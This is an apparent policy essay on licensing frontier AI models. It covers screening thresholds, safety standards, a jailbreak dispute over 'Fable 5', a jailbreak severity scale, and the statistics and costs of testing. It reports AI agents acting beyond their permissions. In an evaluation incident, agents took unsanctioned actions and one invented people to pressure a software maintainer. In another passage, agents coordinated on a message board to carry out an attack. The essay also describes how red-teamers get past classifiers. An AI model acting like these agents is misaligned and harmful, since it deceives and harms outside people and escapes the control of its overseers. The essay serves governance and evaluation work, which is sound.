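The exclusion of open models may not have lasted. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies at the August briefing they were considering adding open models later. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier level. Outsiders can't check whether it included them because the text is unpublished.

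*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Excluding open-weight models from licensing is therefore backwards on safety grounds. A release licence should apply before publication, and testers should measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and trained it further for hacking.

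A capability threshold should leave out most open models without an exemption, because they have trailed the closed frontier. That lag is also the best argument for exempting them, since it means they add less danger. It is also unclear whether an exemption helps their developers. Nolan found some who feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and others who couldn't tell whether they were allowed to submit a model.

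It is also unsettled whether model weights are speech, which complicates any rule for open weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) advises building First Amendment protections into a licence whether or not they are. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path for federal regulation after recent Supreme Court rulings.

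Trump's AI framework depends on voluntary cooperation and was not built for laboratories in hostile countries, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A statute could go further by requiring any company that offers a model to American users to hold a licence, wherever the company is based. It could also require one from American cloud firms that host the weights of foreign models, but it could not stop someone from downloading weights from a server abroad.

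Ropes & Gray warns that developers from friendly countries may alarm their home governments by handing a model to an American signals intelligence agency. A civilian tester would probably face less resistance.

### Modified and internal models

Developers update their models constantly, so requiring a new licence for every update would be impractical. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, that limit is 1.2 × 10^25, which is higher than the EU's threshold for a whole new model. The reinforcement learning in the earlier example used 18%, and removing a model's refusals takes far less, so an outside company could do either without reaching the limit.

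Aviation law has a better approach, letting manufacturers handle minor design changes under simplified procedures but requiring fuller approval for changes that appreciably affect the aircraft's performance or safety. An AI statute could let a developer release bug fixes freely but require a short capability test after further training in a dangerous skill, a large increase in the run-time budget, or the addition of new tools such as unsupervised internet access. Whoever makes the change should be responsible for the test.

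Developers use models internally before releasing them, so the licence requirement needs to apply before release. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face attack to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for each other. According to the independent investigation cited by Protect Democracy, about 1,200 agents eventually coordinated on a message board, and about 700 joined the attack in July.

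The US framework's limits on staff access start too late to help, because staff may have used a model for months before the company submits it. A statute could require the capability test before a developer gives a new model internet access or lets many copies work unsupervised. The test should include the same access and copies because, as De Mooy argues, some risks come from agents working together, and a test of a single model can miss them.

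### A public screen followed by a capability test

The most promising design builds on De Mooy's compromise and combines the rules. The government would use an easily applied public screen to choose which models to examine, then a capability evaluation to decide which of those need a licence.

In one version, a developer would have to notify the agency if any of the following were true:

- Total training, including reinforcement learning and the generation of training data, will exceed 10^25 operations.
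- The model learns from, or builds on, a model that already needs a licence.
- The model passes a stated score on a public hacking test.

The agency would then run its own evaluation and answer "covered" or "not covered" by a fixed date. The 400-billion-parameter model would need testing because of its compute. The distilled model would not meet the first condition, but it would meet the second if the larger model needed a licence.

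With an initial screen, a developer would know before training whether to expect an evaluation, even if it couldn't predict the result. The screen can be broad because a model flagged unnecessarily would only have to take a short test. If 40 models a year crossed the screen and each took one team two weeks, two teams could evaluate them all. The government could also keep its test tasks secret without leaving every developer unsure whether its model needs a licence.

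The screen works only if the agency is quick. With too few testers, dozens of harmless models could be held up waiting for what was meant to be a brief check. The more serious failure is a dangerous model that never triggers the screen, perhaps because a start-up has found a much more efficient training method and put little effort into the public hacking test. Nobody would evaluate that model, so nobody would learn of the mistake until someone misused it. The agency could test a random sample of models that don't trigger the screen to estimate how often this happens, then adjust the conditions. For an open-weight model, though, the result might come after the weights were public.

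## Writing the safety standard

Once an agency decides that a model needs a licence, it must tell the developer what the model has to achieve. Few governments have got this far. Anthropic noted in June that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

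### What a standard has to state

A usable standard has six parts. The table shows them for one hazard, first in the loose wording that often appears in policy documents and then in wording that a developer could design to. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Part | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Misuse in cyberattacks | Someone without expert training uses the model to shut down part of a power grid |
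| Baseline | None given | What that person could do with tools publicly available on January 1 |
| Tolerated level | "Acceptable risk" | At most one extra successful attack per 100 years |
| Measure | "Red-team testing" | The share of serious attempts that get useful help from the model |
| Confidence | "Thoroughly tested" | 95% confidence that the share is below 1% |
| Failure | "Appropriate action" | Vetted users only until the developer fixes the problem; the licence lapses after 30 days |

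The tolerated level and the measure have to match, which takes some arithmetic:

extra attacks per year = serious attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × chance that the model's help makes the difference

Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get this help, and it turns failure into success for one in 1,000 of those who receive it. If the standard allows one extra attack per 100 years, or 0.01 a year, then at most 0.01 ÷ (1,000 × 0.001), or 1%, of those who try can get past the safeguards. If 10,000 people try, the limit falls to 0.1%. Nobody knows the number of attempts to within a factor of ten, so the right limit is at least that uncertain. If the regulator publishes its assumptions, other people can at least correct them.

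*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on aviation and nuclear power, recommends a similar translation. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, then pairs a warning sign, such as a score on a hacking test, with a level of protection that must be in place once the model reaches that score. The framework advises doing most of this work before the final training run, when changes are easier to make.

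How much risk to tolerate is a political choice that engineers can't derive. In 1986, seven years after the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of dying in an accident. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the goal came to about 1 in 2 million. People could disagree with that figure, but plant designers had a clear target.

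### Prescribed measures, performance levels, processes and safety cases

Regulators can write a standard in four main ways.

| Type | Example | Clarity to the developer | Room for judgment | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed measures | Screen every request with a classifier and keep logs for 30 days | High | Little | Fast |
| Performance level | Fewer than 1% of serious attempts succeed | High, if the developer knows roughly how officials will test | Some, mainly in designing the tests | The target lasts, but the tests need replacing |
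| Required process | Assess the risks, set limits, have senior managers sign off | High on the steps, low on the result | A lot, mostly the developer's | Slowly |
| Safety case | Show that the model is safe enough for this use | Low until the agency has accepted a few | A lot, mostly the reviewer's | Slowly |

A regulator that prescribes specific measures could start with those companies already use. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five practices: filtering dangerous material out of training data, further training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use, controlling access, and evaluating it before deployment. An inspector could quickly check whether a developer does all five. But a developer could do all five badly and still pass, or find a better safeguard and get no credit.

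A performance level avoids both problems because it leaves the method to the developer. But the standard also needs to limit how many harmless requests the model refuses, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on safety. China's question bank includes such a limit. Fable 5's new classifier shows the effect of leaving it out, since it satisfied the government but flags more ordinary coding work.

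A standard that requires a process, such as assessing risks, still works as models change because the process applies to any model. But it does not ensure safe results. A developer can carry out every step, conclude that a large risk is acceptable, and still comply fully.

A safety case suits hazards that no test measures well, such as a model that escapes its operators' control. But the developer chooses the argument and may start by assuming that the model is safe. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. An AI agency would need reviewers who could have written the argument themselves, and few such people work outside the companies.

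A sensible licence would probably combine the three types of standard. Fixed measures suit basic security, such as keeping logs and limiting who can copy the weights. Performance levels suit cyberattacks and other misuse that testers can simulate. Safety cases would then cover loss of control.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak under different standards

The dispute over Fable 5 shows how much the wording of a safety standard matters. Anthropic tested weaker models on the software flaws and the one exploit in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. All eight models tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

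Anthropic's defense also relied on what it calls a safety margin. It sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within this margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior. Anthropic classified the Amazon finding, and every other Fable jailbreak reported by then, as minor.

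That is mostly persuasive, but Anthropic's fuller account of Fable's safeguards gives the government some support. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that the classifiers should block, and adds that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that demonstrates an exploit is at least close to what Anthropic says it blocks. The safeguards may therefore have failed by Anthropic's own description, even if the failure gave nobody a new ability.

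Four candidate standards would have treated the case differently:

| Standard | Fable 5 on June 12 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak at all | Fails | So does every other model |
| No universal jailbreak | Passes | Several narrow jailbreaks can add up to a broad one |
| No added capability beyond models already available | Passes, on Anthropic's comparison | Each release can raise the baseline for the next |
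| A set cost to break, plus detection within a set time | Unclear | Needs figures that Anthropic's accounts do not give |

Anthropic warned that a rule against any jailbreak at all would force the industry to stop releasing models. The warning seems right, since Anthropic suspects that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak. But the government never announced such a rule. Anthropic inferred it from losing a product over a single narrow finding.

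A rule against universal jailbreaks would have let Fable stay on the market, because testers had not found one in thousands of hours of attempts. This rule targets the most dangerous failures, but it may not protect enough against a patient attacker. If a break-in takes five steps, an intelligence service with five narrow jailbreaks may not need a universal one. The rule should therefore cover what an attacker could achieve by combining all known jailbreaks.

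The comparison with available models comes closest to testing whether the jailbreak made anyone less safe. Anthropic's evidence on this is good but incomplete. It shows that weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. The public has only Anthropic's assurance that the technique would not have exposed harder flaws in other software.

This rule can also loosen over time. If officials allow each new model to add 10% to what attackers can already do, ten releases multiply the total by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, without any of them breaking the rule. Freezing the baseline would prevent this but would eventually block models because of skills that had become harmless. A better approach is to raise the baseline once a year, and only for abilities that defenders have had time to prepare for.

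The rule on cost and detection is closest to Anthropic's strategy of making universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and catching their users quickly. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. Cost and detection speed can be combined into a single figure, the attacker's cost per attack. Suppose a jailbreak takes 400 hours of skilled work at $150 an hour, or $60,000, and allows five attacks a day. If the developer shuts it down after two days, the attacker has paid $6,000 per attack. If detection takes 20 days, the cost falls to $600. A regulator could set a minimum cost per attack and let developers choose between stronger safeguards and faster monitoring. However, high costs deter criminals more than governments, so the rule would do less to deter the Chinese and Russian intelligence services that worried Washington.

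An open-weight model would nearly always fail this rule. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. The developer would also be unable to detect such a change. Toh and Jain consider the important test for open weights to be whether the safeguards survive deliberate retraining.

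The government's legal ground for the controls was an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. That describes a hazard but leaves out the other five parts of a standard. Taken literally, it might cover any very capable model that foreigners can use, however good its safeguards. Yet officials lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier and made promises about cooperation, which suggests that safeguards mattered. Lutnick's public explanation did not settle this. He wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but engineers could not test for that.

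The officials had some excuse for acting first, because on the evening of June 12 they could not know how far the technique reached, and a foreign intelligence service could already have been using it. That uncertainty would justify demanding a quick fix, or perhaps briefly restricting the affected function. The best rule would have combined a ban on universal jailbreaks, a comparison with a dated baseline and a deadline for repairs. Under that rule, Fable would have stayed available while Anthropic trained the new classifier.

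### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Companies have started to draft a common measure. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners propose a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different targets or attack types it works on
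- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

The total gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if several jailbreaks are worse in combination or if no fix is expected soon. A score of zero for added capability ends the assessment at CJS-0.

Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, shows how the severity of a jailbreak can change over time. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

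On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would also get CJS-0. This is a little suspicious, since Anthropic published the scale just after the dispute and its first question decides the case in the company's favor. Other companies have since backed a similar approach. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Competitors have no reason to vindicate Anthropic, though they all benefit from a lenient scale. Both schemes are proposals, so the industry has agreed on an approach more than on a standard.

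Both draw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes this as a sign that AI companies have accepted, as security teams did years ago, that people need a shared way to describe the severity of problems they can never fully eliminate.

CVSS also shows how a score can become a legal duty. In 2019 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. Because attackers use only a small share of the flaws that exist, two years later CISA added a list of the flaws being exploited, with separate deadlines. A licence could likewise require a developer to fix a CJS-3 jailbreak within seven days and to restrict access at once for a CJS-4, with shorter deadlines if criminals are already using the technique.

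The scale could not be the whole standard. It rates known jailbreaks rather than models, so a model that nobody has tried to break has no score. It also covers only cyberattacks.

### Codes and frameworks already in use

The most complete text is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which is for the most capable models, covers four hazards: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each hazard, the developer defines measurable risk tiers, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead with the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

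The chapter has a kind of baseline, since a developer can skip outside evaluation if it shows that a model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. But the code sets no common tolerated level of risk, because each developer writes its own tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates this by drafting the document that a hypothetical developer might produce under the code, with sample wording and placeholders for the company to fill in. An agency could turn the chapter into a licence condition by setting the tiers itself.

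California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, so making compliance with the law a licence condition would mostly hold them to their own promises. But the law also makes them explain how they incorporate national and international standards, so if a good federal standard were written, their frameworks would have to address it. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed these frameworks should be.

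California may soon go further. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom and released on November 18 sets out next steps on mandatory safety standards and calls for emergency shutdown powers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) adds that Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January.

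Much of this comes from the companies' own frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve, from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and South Korea's Naver. They share a structure in which the developer tightens security for the weights and limits on use once a model reaches a dangerous capability. That structure would work well in a licence, but the commitments would not, because a company can rewrite them. In its 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be understandable for a company facing competition, but a licence condition that relaxed whenever a rival skipped safeguards would not protect the public.

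CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones, which mirror industry practice, became law. So the statutes and the company frameworks are now similar, but their agreement is weak evidence that the standards are strict enough.

At the federal level, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework explains how to organize risk management but explicitly does not prescribe a risk tolerance. NIST's later draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models is more relevant, but it is also voluntary. CAISI has the testing experience to write a performance standard. But according to Anthropic, CAISI praised Fable's safeguards without giving a pass mark, so the company couldn't tell from the praise whether they were strong enough.

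### Hazard levels from nuclear safety and biology

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal that appeared in November 2026, would have the government fill this gap. It names no author, and the copy in circulation is on a Washington Sun website, so it is hard to know who supports it politically.

The plan would give NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies six months to write a common scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and officials would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners inside the leading companies would check that the safeguards match the hazard level.

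One of its two models is the Energy Department's system for nuclear facilities. A facility belongs in category 1 if an accident could seriously affect people beyond the site, category 2 if the serious effects would stay on the site, and category 3 if they would stay close to the accident. The department assigns the category mainly by the quantity of radioactive material and assumes at first that the safeguards fail. The safeguards that the operator must install are determined afterwards.

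Applying this to AI would clear up a confusion in the June dispute. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have the same hazard level because they share an underlying model. Fable could meet the requirements for that level through strong safeguards and be released to the public, while Mythos could meet them by remaining restricted to vetted users.

The other model is the four biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for laboratories. Level 1 covers work with harmless microbes, and level 4 covers viruses such as Ebola, which researchers handle in sealed rooms and full-body suits. Anthropic adapted this idea for its own safety levels in 2023. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has an appendix of principles for grading AI risks.

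Both regulatory models depend on knowing what a facility contains. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and a laboratory knows which virus it has ordered, but an AI model's abilities can be discovered only through testing and may grow when someone gives it better tools. Under the proposal, riskier models would also get stronger protection, but it doesn't state how much risk may remain, so the agencies would still have to make that decision, which is the hardest one. The proposal's strength is that developers could look up the level that applies to them and know what to build. Six months might be enough to write a rough first version for cyberattacks, where testers have the most experience, but it looks very optimistic for loss of control.

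### Why standards take years

In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) marked up a proposal for governing frontier AI and pointed out that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not exist yet. Nobody had a metric for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and there was no pool of certified assessors. The institute expected filling these gaps to take several years.

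Part of the delay is scientific. Qiao and colleagues think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not understood well enough, though they still want governments to set capability thresholds in advance. Experts who disagree about whether a model could escape control will not agree on a test for it. But more research can't resolve disagreement about how much risk is tolerable. Someone with authority has to choose, and some people will find the choice reckless while others find it too cautious.

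Models also change while committees are still writing the standard. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to the riskier Astra in little more than two months, whereas international technical standards commonly take about three years to develop.

The European Union has already had this problem with a different part of its AI Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, and companies were to rely on technical standards for the details. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 30, 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft went out for public comment only in October 2025.

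In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties until a set time after it had confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. In 2026 the Parliament and member states chose fixed dates instead. The duties for stand-alone systems would begin on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

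The fixed dates were the better choice, because a company can plan for a date more easily than for an official's announcement. But the Act had also empowered the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies failed. Provisional specifications would have let at least some of the duties begin on time.

The EU's Code of Practice for frontier models was also late, by about ten weeks, but the duties for new models still began on schedule in August 2025. A small group of experts drafted the code in under a year, with comments from about a thousand participants. They finished in time by postponing the hardest choices and leaving the detailed thresholds to developers.

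American legislators face the same trade-off. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, as the strongest of three current bills. The Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, so for most of those 18 months officials could stop a model without a finished standard to judge it by. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

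### Would early standards lock in mistakes?

Opponents of early standards can point to cases such as American headlamps. From 1940, American cars had to use sealed-beam headlamps, a good design at the time. The rule specified the lamp itself, so American drivers had to wait until 1983 for the replaceable-bulb headlamps that European cars already had. An AI rule that required a particular kind of classifier, for example, could become outdated in the same way within a year.

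The headlamp rule failed because it prescribed a design. A rule that specified how far the driver must be able to see, and how much glare the lamps could cause other drivers, would have allowed the better lamps at once. The objection is therefore strong against prescribed measures and much weaker against performance levels, though it still has some force there because a bad test can steer research toward passing it.

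Revision is the other protection. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to adopt "consensus safeguards" now and strengthen them as capabilities evolve. China's committee has revised its framework every year since 2024, though guidance is easier to revise than a binding rule. If the agency keeps its test methods in guidance, Congress could make that guidance expire after a year unless the agency renews it.

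The opposite mistake is also a risk, because a law that adopts "consensus" safeguards, the ones companies already accept, may make a low bar permanent. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes a reasonable division of labor, in which governments build on industry practice but keep authority over the requirements. It also recommends mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which is notable because Microsoft would have to submit to it.

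Waiting also does harm, because officials will act with or without a standard. The government wrote the June letter without publishing a draft, taking comments or setting an expiry date, and the letter set a precedent that every American developer now has to take into account. Even a flawed provisional standard would have given Anthropic and the Commerce Department the same text to argue about.

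## Testing a model against the standard

The example in the last section required 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of serious attempts to misuse a model succeed. To check whether a model meets such a standard, testers must get access to it, measure what it can do, attack its safeguards, compare it with models people can already use, and report the results. Anthropic and outside testers did much of this before the June launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The published results show what such testing can and cannot establish.

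### Getting access

Testers need the model without safeguards, to see what a thief or a successful jailbreaker would get, and with them, to see what an ordinary customer gets. In the system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) published at the launch, Anthropic (2026) accordingly measures hacking skill on Mythos 5 and the strength of the safeguards mainly on Fable 5.

Under its agreements with developers, CAISI can test models before or after release and in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements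 to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

A voluntary agreement doesn't guarantee access to the next model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 before its release but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that this caused concern in the British government. Ticong could not establish why Anthropic treated the two models differently. Under a licensing law, a developer that withheld its model would not get a licence.

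### Measuring dangerous capability

AISI begins with short exercises in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. It then moves to "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises in April 2026. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

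Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate doubled. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. If a licence threshold were "completes the range more than half the time", the two versions would fall on opposite sides of it, even though the results don't reliably show a difference between them.

Testers can learn more from each attempt by grading partial progress. ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, divides an attack into 16 stages. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 completed 10.4 stages on average, compared with 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.4 for GPT-5.5. In a separate test on Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 9% of its attempts.

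These tests also make attacks easier than in reality. The Firefox test leaves out some of the browser's defenses, and AISI's ranges have no defenders who respond to an alarm. AISI has since built a harder range with antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed that range when AISI tested Mythos 5.

Capability testing can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July, in which seven models had internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring.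 A testing agency therefore has to budget for containment as well as for hackers.

### Attacking the safeguards

Fable 5 has two layers of cyber classifiers. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. To test these layers, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that its older, weaker models could usually complete. If an attacker failed to get Fable to do a task, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of skill on Fable's part.

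| Who attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private contest, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, on Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, mostly on the Opus 4.8 variant | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another method | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
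| AISI, on Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

The AISI result is the most worrying, because its experts got answers on finding and exploiting flaws within hours. They could not reliably extract a complete long attack, so Anthropic could fairly state that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But the technique worked in more than one area of hacking and might have counted as universal under a stricter definition. A standard that bans universal jailbreaks has to define the term before testing starts. AISI also described its findings as interim and was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

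The public contest's results look far more reassuring, but its entrants spent an average of 36 seconds on each attempt and lacked two methods that real attackers could use. They could not run highly automated attacks, because they had no direct programming access to the model, and they could not rewind a conversation after the classifier blocked it.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose each attack has the same chance p of success, and no attack affects another. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

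(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who makes 300 attempts without a success can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, which would just satisfy the example standard. But if users make a million attempts, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 successes. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 attempts without a success, and even that rate would mean ten successes in a million attempts.

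The test can also fail a good model. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a tenth of what the standard allows, the chance of no successes in 300 attempts is 0.999^300, or 74%, so the model fails about a quarter of the time. Allowing one success in 475 attempts gives the public the same assurance and raises this model's chance of passing to about 92%. A regulator should therefore prefer a larger test that allows a few successes to a smaller one that allows none.

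The same method, applied to the public contest's two successes in 100,000 attempts, puts the upper bound at only about 6 in 100,000. AISI's experts still broke through within hours, because skilled attacks aren't independent. Attackers learn from each failure what the classifier catches. Once one of them finds a technique that works, later attempts with it will probably succeed too, including those by anyone who gets a copy.

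Attempts by the same team also resemble each other, so they carry less information than their number suggests. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula:

effective attempts = total attempts ÷ (1 + (attempts per team − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if a team's attempts have nothing in common and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. If ten teams make 30 attempts each and the correlation is 0.5, the 300 attempts give only as much information as 300 ÷ 15.5, or about 19, independent attempts, so the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 15%.

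A better pass mark would specify the number of testers and the hours each one works. If 59 experts each spend 40 hours working independently on a model and none finds a universal jailbreak, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar experts would find one in that time. At $150 an hour, this costs $354,000. Getting the figure below 1% would take 299 experts, and there may not be that many good ones to hire. The result also applies only to people like those in the test, so it gives little assurance about a foreign intelligence service with a year to work on the model.

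Since the sample can't represent the best attackers, testers should also check what happens after a safeguard fails. They could use a jailbreak that the developer's monitoring team doesn't know about and time how long the team takes to notice and stop it.

### Comparing with models already on the market

If the standard depends on how much capability a model adds to what is already available, testers must also run the same tasks on rival models, with the same tools, number of attempts and computing budget. A government can do this more easily than a private firm, because developers rarely give other companies access to their models with the safeguards removed.

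Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 adds nothing to what hackers could do with Opus 4.8, because most of its services send requests flagged by the classifiers to that older model. In the ExploitBench tests, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A tester would want to know what the model had already produced by then, since an attacker could keep that work. The 410 attempts also consist of ten tries at each of 41 flaws, so they are far from independent.

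### Reporting the results

A useful report gives the version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and every failure, so that another team can repeat the work. Testers can publish the scores and the method without releasing the test tasks, and they can withhold any working jailbreak until the developer fixes it.

AISI publishes much of its work, including the account of its own mistakes in July. CAISI has become less open since officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports. In response, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter to the White House on June 26.

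The public therefore relies heavily on the companies' own documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google to judge how far outsiders could verify them. Such reviews can reveal missing information, but they can't confirm that a reported score is right.

### The people and money required

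If the tests already exist, a rough plan for one model might look like this:

| Step | People | Time | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Two security specialists and a lawyer | One week under an existing agreement | A secure connection or isolated machines |
| Capability | Four engineers and hacking specialists | Two weeks | 3 billion tokens: three ranges, ten runs each |
| Safeguards | 59 outside experts | 40 hours each | Little by hand, much more if automated |
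| Comparison | Two engineers | One week | 9 billion tokens for three rival models |
| Reporting | The four testers and a secrecy reviewer | One week | Almost none |

The token figures use AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the computing costs $120,000. The think tank IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, so the plan's 18 weeks of staff time add roughly $120,000. The outside experts bring the total to about $600,000 per model. A developer that spends billions on a model could easily pay that as a fee, but testing 20 models a year would cost $12 million.

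CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, by IFP's count, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. That would pay for at most 43 technical employees, with nothing left for computing. CAISI also has to write standards and study Chinese models. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a request to raise its regular budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. IFP thinks $26 million would cover basic evaluations and $84 million would cover all of CAISI's work.

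Congress has discussed similar amounts. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs close to $100 million. Britain devotes a much larger share of government spending to its institute. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match that share.

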